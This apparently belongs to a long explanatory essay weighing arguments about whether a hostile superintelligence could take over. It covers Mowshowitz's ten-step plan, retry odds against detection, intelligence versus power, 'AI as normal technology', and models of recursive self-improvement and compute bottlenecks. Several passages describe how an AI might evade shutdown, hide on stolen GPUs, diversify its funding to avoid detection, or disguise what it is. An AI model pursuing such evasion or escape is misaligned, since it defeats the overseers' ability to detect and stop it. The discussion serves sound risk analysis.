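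Silver's mistake was to assume that Trump would still have no better than even odds at the next stage after winning four. The original 2 percent wasn't necessarily wrong, because a forecaster can reasonably think something unlikely and then see it happen. People find it difficult to raise the odds of later stages even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They also tend to choose probabilities in the middle, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. For Mowshowitz's plan to have a 90 percent chance overall, its ten steps must average about 99 percent each, which sounds overconfident to most people even when it's true.

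Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong. One famous wrong forecast doesn't show that forecasters who multiply stages usually give estimates that are too low, and the exercise helps identify where people disagree. Mowshowitz used it for that purpose when he asked about his steps separately and discovered how many people doubted the fourth.

### Backup plans

Mowshowitz replies to Marcus differently in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never describe a chain of events in which a single failure would save humanity. The AI in their story prepares several options, expects many of them to fail, and changes course when they do. Some people may even suspect what is going on.

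Mowshowitz thinks another reviewer, Nostream, makes a related mistake. Nostream put the risk from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and argued that accepting any one of several differences between the book's account and the real world should lower your estimate. Mowshowitz calls this a "conjunction fallacy fallacy", in which someone rules out one chain of events leading to disaster and assumes things will then probably be fine.

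Backups can greatly increase a plan's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of success each time it attempts one of the ten steps. If it can make up to three independent attempts at each step, its chance of passing a given step is 87.5 percent, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 0.1 percent to 26 percent. With up to five attempts, its chance of completing the plan rises to 73 percent.

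But this assumes that failing costs nothing. Suppose instead that one failed attempt in five gets the AI caught and ends the plan:

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing the plan if failures are harmless | Chance if one failure in five ends the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three | 26% | 8% |
| Five | 73% | 15% |
| No limit | Nearly 100% | 16% |

If some failures would get the AI shut down, extra attempts soon stop helping, because an AI that needs many attempts will probably be caught during one. A failed scam is easy to survive, since people run scams every day and the police rarely suspect that a superintelligence is responsible. A failed attempt to take over a government would be much harder to survive. Mowshowitz would object that people wouldn't manage to shut the AI down even then, and if he is right, far fewer failures would end in a shutdown.

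The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail for different reasons. Suppose the AI hires through a software company, a charity and a criminal gang, but pays all of them from accounts at the same bank. If the bank freezes the accounts, the AI loses all three at once. The AI could foresee this and use several banks, but it might find it harder to avoid a cause of failure that affects everything it does, such as a rival AI looking for it or a worldwide shortage of the chips it runs on.

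At step 4 the large number of possible routes makes the AI less likely to succeed, because any serious project could produce a rival and the AI has to stop them all. If there were five projects and it had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, it would have a 59 percent chance of stopping all five.

People can also overestimate an event's likelihood when they list many ways it could happen, just as they can underestimate it when they list many stages it must pass through, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If you think of ten independent ways for an AI to win and give each a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 65 percent. If the real chance of each is 2 percent, the total is only 18 percent. Few people could reliably tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance for an event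 that has never happened. The post observes that people seldom do this calculation. They just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate unstated.

An argument from many routes can still be right, since its estimates for the individual routes may be accurate or even too low. But a defender of the takeover argument can't establish a high probability just by adding routes, and Marcus can't establish a low one just by adding steps. Both have to show that their estimates for the individual routes or steps are about right.

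### What Mowshowitz expects

Mowshowitz made the AI's plan ordinary to show how little it needs, but afterwards he worried that he had led readers to think it could only hire people and make money. They might then imagine an underdog film in which a few brave humans outwit the machine. He wrote that the exercise was "perhaps" somewhat dishonest and rather foolish, because he expects a real superintelligence to do much worse things than his rules allow.

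Mowshowitz's restrictions on the AI make his argument lopsided. If the limited AI would win, an unlimited one with the same aims surely would too, but if the limited one would lose, you learn very little about an AI that can improve itself or invent new weapons. So he can consistently offer the plan as support for his view and not count it against his view when people reject the plan. But he then needs another argument to persuade people who think the plan would fail, and he can't assume that self-improvement and new technology will work, because many of them doubt those as well.

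Mowshowitz also left others to imagine the AI losing to the kind of resistance Marcus expects. Marcus quotes the Prussian general Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and expects people to fight back after the AI's first attack. He thinks an AI victory is possible but not inevitable. Mowshowitz is very confident that this is wrong, but points out that it hardly affects the practical conclusion, because a large chance of a hostile superintelligence winning would still be an excellent reason not to build one.

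In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz puts Yudkowsky's confidence that everyone would die at about 98 percent, which he calls extreme but much less absurd than 2 percent. He is less sure mainly because he can imagine someone giving a superintelligence good aims at the first attempt, in which case it would have no reason to carry out the plan. This doubt has little to do with the ten steps. To be 98 percent sure that everyone would die, you have to be at least 98 percent sure both that the AI would have bad aims and that an AI with bad aims would win.

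## Whether greater intelligence means greater power

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are both surer that a hostile superintelligence would win than that any particular plan of theirs would work. Without the plans, their argument is short:

1. A superintelligence would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. In a conflict, whoever is better at achieving outcomes wins.
3. So a hostile superintelligence would beat us.

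The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first line is about cognitive tasks and the second is about achieving outcomes. Someone who can design a bridge may still be unable to get it built over the town's objections. The argument also needs the premise that an AI better than us at cognitive work would become better than us at achieving outcomes, soon enough to matter and from a weak starting position.

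The premise that greater intelligence means greater power could fail in several ways. An AI might remain an adviser whom people can ignore, or gain power so slowly that people have decades to respond. It might also be better than us at everything and still start too far behind to catch up. Stockfish beats every human from an even start, but a good club player would beat it if it began with only its king and pawns.

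In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly takes it for granted that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would then lose control. He notes that many people doubt this assumption. Even if it is true, a takeover doesn't necessarily follow, because he counts money and control of widely useful technologies as power. An AI could have plenty of both without ruling anyone, as large companies do now.

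### Whether the definition contains the conclusion

Some definitions of superintelligence seem to include the missing premise that greater intelligence means greater power. MIRI's introduction to the danger, *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Mowshowitz describes the AI in his polls as more capable than us "by construction". Yudkowsky's phrase "actually useful cognitive power" excludes cognitive power that turns out to be useless. If surpassing our military capacity means being able to win a war against us, the AI's victory follows from the definition.

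Patel, who admits having made this mistake, also considers a much narrower definition of intelligence, roughly the ability to manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes. That definition makes it easier to believe that engineers will build a superhuman AI, but much harder to see why the AI would end up in charge.

Defenders can reply that the scenario is conditional. It is true that a car with a top speed of 300 miles an hour would outrun the police, even though the speed is stipulated, but anyone who says so still needs evidence that such a car could be built. Similarly, Mowshowitz can stipulate a very capable AI and ask whether humanity would lose to it. That question is substantive, since nearly half the people who answered his final poll thought the AI would probably fail. But the dispute then moves to whether such a system can exist, and how soon anyone could develop one from the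 systems we have.

This reply works only if "superintelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout. Much of the evidence that superhuman AI is coming consists of scores on mathematics problems, programming tasks and exams, which measure cognitive skill. Someone who uses those scores to show that superintelligence is near, and then uses the broad definition to show that it would win, is using the word in two senses. MIRI comes close to doing this when it argues that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly, because it would outdo us at developing technology to the same degree that AIs have already "outpaced humans on hundreds of benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard test in which an AI usually has no opponent and doesn't have to raise money.

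Beyond the argument from definition, MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do nearly two hundred years of work every week. MIRI argues that their better technology would let them beat us, just as a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. It concedes that they couldn't develop technology 10,000 times faster than we do, because tests take time, but expects them to need far fewer tests.

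This argument tries to supply the missing premise by explaining how better thinking would turn into military victory. But in the comparison between armies, modern soldiers would beat medieval ones because of ten centuries of accumulated knowledge and the mines, refineries and factories that make their weapons, not because they are cleverer. The example is good evidence that technology wins wars, but not that a clever newcomer could acquire the technology by thinking.

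### Humans and other apes

Defenders of these scenarios have better evidence in our own species. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet humans decide whether they have any forest left to live in. If a modest difference between brains put one kind of ape in charge of the others, a larger difference could put an AI in charge of us. Like the AI in these scenarios, the first humans started out weak, with no money, factories or guns.

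The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this gives raw intelligence too much credit. We are far more powerful than human hunter-gatherers were because of the technology, knowledge and culture that people built up and passed on through language. He argues that one human living in the wild couldn't take over a band of chimpanzees, despite being much cleverer than any of them. The first AI slightly smarter than us would be in a similar position. It would also lack the advantage that language gave humans over other animals, because its opponents could already talk to one another and work together.

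The timing of human history supports Barnett. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for about 96 percent of our history we had brains much like today's but very little of today's power. That counts against expecting a takeover in weeks. Still, human intelligence seems to have been necessary. Chimpanzees have had at least as long as we have and never built up anything like our culture, presumably because they can't learn and teach nearly as much.

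An AI wouldn't have to wait for culture to accumulate, because developers train it on much of what humanity has written down, including textbooks, manuals and computer code. Developers can also copy it. People have to teach each new doctor from the beginning, but a company that has trained one good medical AI can run it in every hospital, and might train all the copies on what each one learns. If a health service used such a system in place of 100,000 doctors, it could collect about 270 years of clinical experience every day. So if Barnett is right that cooperation and shared knowledge made humans powerful, AIs might eventually have more of both than we do.

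The reply has limits. Copies of an AI pool their experience only if someone builds them to do so. Different AIs might trust one another more easily by reading each other's code, but they would have to know that the code they were shown was the code running. An AI also inherits our knowledge but not our property, and even that knowledge is incomplete because organisations leave much of what they know unwritten.

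The ape comparison therefore gives little reason to think that one clever AI would overpower billions of people who have machines and institutions. It is a better reason to worry about a large population of AIs that learn and cooperate better than we do, although we can't use it to estimate how many years they would need.

### Scientists and the leaders they served

In his review for Understanding AI, Lee compares clever people with powerful ones. During the Second World War, physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped break German codes. None of them gained much political power. Their work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who were less gifted at science but had no trouble staying in charge. Lee argues that the scientists' ideas were useless without a government to enrich uranium and intercept messages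 on a huge scale. He adds that wealth and fame have helped Donald Trump's career at least as much as raw intelligence has.

An obvious objection is that these scientists weren't trying to take over, since most of them wanted the Allies to win and were content to help. But Szilard did try to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he circulated a petition urging Truman not to use it on Japan without first making surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition had no effect, and Szilard's understanding of the bomb gave him no control over it once the army had it.

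Another answer is that Fermi was brilliant at physics, but winning elections and commanding armies take other skills. Roosevelt was very good at negotiation and political strategy, so his power came partly from cognitive skill. A superintelligence would also be better than us at these.

The main weakness in Lee's argument is that differences in intelligence among humans are small. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to sceptics from the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that Mozart was obviously smarter than a tree shrew, but nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein. If everyone you study has roughly the same intelligence, other things will explain most of the differences in their power, even if a much larger difference in intelligence would be decisive.

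Intelligence could explain little of the variation in power among people and still make a far more intelligent AI more powerful than a person with great resources. Suppose, for illustration, that power equals intelligence plus three times resources, each measured in standard deviations from the human average, and that the two are unrelated among people. Intelligence would then explain only a tenth of the variation in people's power, and clever people would often work for rich ones. But an AI 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 3 below in resources would score 20 − 9 = 11, while a person of average intelligence whose resources are 3 standard deviations above average would score 9.

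This result assumes that intelligence can make up for missing resources. If power were instead the lower of your intelligence and your resources, the AI would score −3, and making it smarter wouldn't help. Both formulas are compatible with what Lee observed, since both allow a poor genius to work for a rich but mediocre person. We can't easily learn from history which is closer to the truth for an AI, because no human has ever been 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence.

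Intelligence can probably substitute for resources to some extent, depending on the task. A clever enough thief can get money without starting with any, but enriching uranium requires a supply of it.

### Winning by numbers

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets aside extreme intelligence and asks how many AIs there would be if each were only about as capable as a human. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it for a short time, so a company that had just trained a human-level AI would already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated that it could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

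Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and a running copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. The number of copies rises in proportion to the training computation and falls in proportion to the computation each copy needs. If each copy needs a hundred times as much, perhaps because it reasons at length before it acts, there would be about 3 million copies.

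Karnofsky's version is easier to accept in some respects. We don't have to imagine what a mind far beyond ours could do, because we already know that hundreds of millions of educated people can do a great deal. It also avoids the trouble with Fermi and Turing, who were individuals among millions. But a country of that size normally also has farms, ports and an army. The copies would exist only on chips that somebody else owned, powered and could switch off. If they tried to hide, they might have to manage with much less computing power, as Sable did after its escape.

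However, the copies might not need to hide if people were already paying them to work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for something like Karnofsky's population, and thinks everybody would know if one existed. Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He thinks the geniuses might be capable and hostile enough to disguise what they were, or the laboratory might keep them secret for its own reasons. Either way, people could be relying on a powerful population of AIs without recognising it. Whether those AIs would work together against us is a separate question from how many there are.

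### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for distinguishing intelligence from power, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but doubt that this has to make it powerful, meaning able to modify its environment.

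Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as two steps, in which more capable AIs gain more power and then humans lose control of them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and do, however capable they become.

They also divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, which gradually spread through society, a process called diffusion. Every stage takes time, and a breakthrough in invention doesn't automatically speed up the later stages. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly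 affected measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and retrained their staff.

Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, developed a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals that have had this kind of experience are cautious about the next program.

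In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander and his colleagues accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious users, and argue that the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of US government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week.

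These figures show that AI can get around slow institutions, since a doctor with a phone doesn't need a committee's permission to use it. They show much less about how far people depend on it. Knight First Amendment Institute figures from August 2024 show that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander and his colleagues reply that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is true, and it makes AI's influence hard to measure.

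The AI Futures Project also argues that a dangerous outcome doesn't require adoption throughout the economy. The groups that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies already use their newest models and face few rules about doing so. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address the military part of this argument because their essay explicitly excludes military AI. They have good reasons, such as the secrecy surrounding it, but it is a large omission for anyone who wants to use their essay to argue against takeover scenarios.

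In September 2025 they restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which says that Alexander's response mostly talks past them. Their position doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it, and the obstacles to replacing it are largely institutional.

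But Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. People could give up limits that they ought to maintain. If companies and armies hand their systems over to AI because it saves money or wins battles, the AI will have the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep from it.

The two sides also disagree about which human abilities to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They predict, for example, that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams using simple software, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be close to current human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that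 human ability isn't fixed, because better tools, including AI, improve it.

This is a fair point about forecasting, but it is less comforting in a conflict with AI, because people who use AI are stronger than people without it only while the AI works for them. If they did most of their planning with a system that had turned against them, their combined ability would not protect them.

### More output without more results

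Researchers have begun to measure how much of AI's cognitive output turns into something people want. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, matches a different kind of evidence to each stage. Benchmarks measure the methods, and "uplift" studies test how much better people do with a product. Surveys track early use, and economic statistics eventually show whether firms have changed how they work. A good result at one stage may be followed by a disappointing one at the next. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

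In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in software. By 2025 AI clearly excelled at self-contained coding problems, but its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and appeared modest.

AI could speed up coding much more than it increases the number of programs published, if other work is a bottleneck. Suppose that coding is half the work of producing a new program, and that the other half is deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI makes only the coding three times as fast, each program takes two thirds as long, so programmers can publish 1.5 times as many. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the number. This limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other half too. Defenders of the takeover argument assume that a superintelligence would do so, at least for the parts that consist of thinking.

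Radiology shows a similar gap. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a collection of tasks. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a stronger claim from the AI researcher François Chollet, that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end without supervision. That is a demanding test, because an AI could do nine tenths of a job and still fail it.

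This evidence counts against the idea that better cognitive work brings proportionately better results, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI acting for itself. The radiologist's employer has to think about patients, lawsuits and staff, and can decide that the new system isn't worth the trouble. A hostile AI wouldn't need the average firm to reorganise around it. It could concentrate on the few places where cognitive skill brings results quickly, and it would have no reason to care about safety rules unless breaking them got it caught. Today's systems are also weak evidence about one that could do a whole project by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that somebody could consistently accept one set without the other.

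An AI acting for itself would also face problems that firms don't. A company that installs an AI already has premises, customers, a bank account and employees who know how things are done, yet it often takes years to benefit. A hostile AI would have to acquire all of these or do without them, without openly explaining what it wanted them for, and it would still depend on physical tests and other people's factories. Slow adoption by willing firms shows that useful advice can take years to change an organisation even when everyone involved wants it to work, but it doesn't set a minimum time for a takeover.

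## How fast an AI could make itself smarter

An AI that couldn't defeat humanity today might still help build one that could. AI companies employ thousands of people to improve their systems. If the systems did this work themselves, each generation could build a successor that was better at it, and a company might quickly go from an AI about as clever as its staff to one far cleverer. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky's older scenarios use it to explain where the overwhelmingly intelligent AI comes from.

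An AI could make itself smarter by doing AI research, without rewriting itself while it runs. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, and they find a way to do the same work with half the computation. The company can now run two million of them on the same chips, or a million better ones, and set them to look for the next improvement. The discovery has doubled software efficiency, which rises as a system needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. Software efficiency has risen quickly even with people doing the research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better methods cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. More and better chips would help too, but factories take years to build, so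 people who expect AI to improve very fast mostly expect the gains to come from software.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on where progress comes from

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that reinvested its intelligence in making itself smarter would improve faster and faster or stall, and he looked for evidence in the fossil record. Large brains use a lot of energy, yet evolution kept enlarging our ancestors' brains. He inferred that the benefit of added brain size was growing, probably because the brain's wiring was improving as well.

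That counts against sharply diminishing returns below the human level. It is weaker evidence about machines above that level. Yudkowsky himself thinks the difficulties facing evolution, human engineers and AI engineers almost certainly follow different curves.

Hanson had given a different answer in their 2008 debate. He thought technology improves through many small innovations, most of which spread to whoever can use them. A firm that improves its own tools still depends on the rest of the world for nearly everything else, and its rivals soon buy or copy what it invents. He used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to make tools that would help his team make better tools. The tools eventually changed how everyone works, but his team never got far ahead of the rest of the world.

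Yudkowsky replies that people are bad at combining their thinking, so we may learn little about a single better mind from the record of human groups. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet, and he won. But a crowd of mostly amateurs voting on a move is a poor model of an industry whose specialists publish, sell and copy one another's results. Several AI companies now release systems of similar ability within months of one another, much as Hanson would have expected. People directed the research behind those systems, though, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when people no longer direct it.

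### When progress speeds up

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once.

Suppose AIs do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles how much research they do each month. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. But the AIs are working twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six.

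If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. The AIs are again working twice as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long. If the first takes one year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
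|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | About 6 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

When *r* is 2, any number of doublings takes less than three and a half years in total. Unlimited doublings can't actually happen, because no program can do useful work with no computation, so the formula must fail at some point. When *r* is only a little above 1, progress still speeds up, but the change is hard to notice at first.

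The length of the first doubling matters too. If it took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. Even with *r* at 0.5, the AIs would become eight times as efficient in seven months, so a loop that eventually slows down could still produce a dangerous burst of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1 for AI, because they take software efficiency and the research effort behind it to have both roughly tripled each year. This estimate is shaky, and *r* needs to be known precisely. They also list one estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year and another, for small models, of only 1.5-fold. With the same growth in research effort, tenfold growth would make *r* about 2.1, which implies an explosion, while 1.5-fold growth would make it about 0.4, which implies a slow decline.

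The observed pace of AI progress won't settle how fast an AI could make itself smarter. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An improvement in an AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but every advance makes the next one harder to find. The reproduction number is the first effect divided by the second. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to bigger ones in later generations, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. A company with a number below 1 can still progress quickly by buying more chips and hiring more people. The number can also pass 1 without anyone noticing an acceleration for some time.

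The time it takes to develop each generation also limits how fast an AI can improve itself, and extra researchers can't remove that limit. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes four months to design, train and test, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every four months, even with a billion AI researchers.

Burtsev's model also implies that the whole industry could take off even if Hanson is right that innovations come from everywhere and spread widely. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and an advance at either one helps both equally. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined number is 1.2. Any single AI would then face a world that had also advanced, but people would have just as little time to adjust.

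The abilities that improve fastest might also be too narrow for a takeover. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Nobody has a quick automatic test for whether a plan to deceive a government would succeed, so an AI could become superb at tuning AI systems but remain mediocre at politics. They also think this narrow progress could spread to other skills, for example if such an AI discovered how to make its successors learn new subjects from very few examples.

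### Whether computing power would hold it back

AI researchers learn what works mainly by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million new AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting to use the chips.

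Economists often describe this kind of bottleneck with a formula for constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The number *a* sets the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace it. Suppose K and L are both 1 today, *a* is 0.5, and K stays fixed while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output stays below 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

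| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

These are multiples of today's pace of research. At twice that pace, researchers would do ten years of work in five. At 32 times, they would do it in less than four months. In both cases, they would slow down as new ideas became harder to find.

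Published economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by a co-author of a report on the subject from the research group Forethought. Another group, Epoch AI, used a study of American manufacturing that implies −0.4, and concluded that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out. The Forethought co-author expects a value between −0.2 and 0 and gives several reasons for thinking that AI research is different from a factory:

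- The economic studies measure what happens when a firm hires more workers. They don't measure what happens when the workers become smarter or think faster.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Firms reorganise to make use of plentiful labour if they have enough time, which is why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days.
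- Most of the estimates imply that unlimited numbers of perfect researchers couldn't speed up AI progress even thirtyfold, which the co-author finds hard to believe.

A sceptic can respond to the point about experiments that use less compute by saying that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. The co-author replies that the world has had enough chips for fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, and progress hasn't slowed. This seems a good answer. The last reason is much weaker, because it rests on conversations with AI researchers about something none of them has seen.

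One commenter objects to the formula itself. Suppose the only person working on AI were Bob, who thought ten times slower than everyone else. Someone in Bob's world could also set K and L to 1 and conclude that billions of geniuses would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. We already make progress much faster than that, so the limits in the table depend on assuming that today's mix of people and chips is about balanced.

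Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate directly how well labour can replace computing power in AI laboratories, and call its results inconclusive. The manufacturing studies mostly cover about twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. The Forethought co-author estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year. Cunningham and colleagues add that many past improvements work well only in very large models, so a company might discover excellent methods and then have to wait for the chips to use them.

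### The brain as a limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a self-improving AI could gain so much. Yudkowsky has long described the brain as falling far short of what physics allows, which would leave such an AI enormous room to do better. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that Yudkowsky used the wrong comparison. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, but a working computer must also keep its bits reliable and send them along wires, which takes far more energy. Taking this into account, Cannell thinks the brain is close to the best that an ordinary computer could do with the same energy. He expects chips to approach similar limits, and he thinks the brain's way of learning would be hard to beat too. On this view, an AI could overtake us by using more hardware and training,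 but it couldn't become a thousand times smarter overnight by rewriting its software.

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's estimate of the energy that wires need. Even if all of Cannell's figures are correct, the limits they describe may not protect us. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, which costs around five cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A machine that needed a thousand times as much energy for the same thinking would cost about $50 a day to power, less than many people earn in two hours. An AI company also doesn't have to build a mind that can live on food and fit through the birth canal, as evolution did.

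Cannell's limit matters more for an AI that is hiding. If Sable has only 2,000 stolen GPUs and its software is already nearly as good as it can be, it has to get more hardware before it can become much smarter, and doing so is likely to get it noticed. It is unclear how close today's software is to such a limit, but efficiency has kept rising quickly so far.

### What researchers measured in 2026

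Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI self-improvement already sustains itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For self-improvement to sustain itself, they calculate, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the total gain would have to be about ninefold. In a survey by Anthropic, staff reported that its AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent a point, which is too little.

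The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If so, the loop is further below the threshold. But the threshold assumes that *r* is 1. If *r* were 2.1, as the fastest estimate of efficiency growth implies, each point would need to add only about 7 percent, and a true fourfold gain would be enough to reach the threshold. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did.

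Surveys like this are weak evidence. In a separate survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to one of Anthropic's risk reports, the reviewers cite their own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. They also think Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it.

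Anthropic has tried to measure the automation of AI research and development more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026, which grades each kind of task from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

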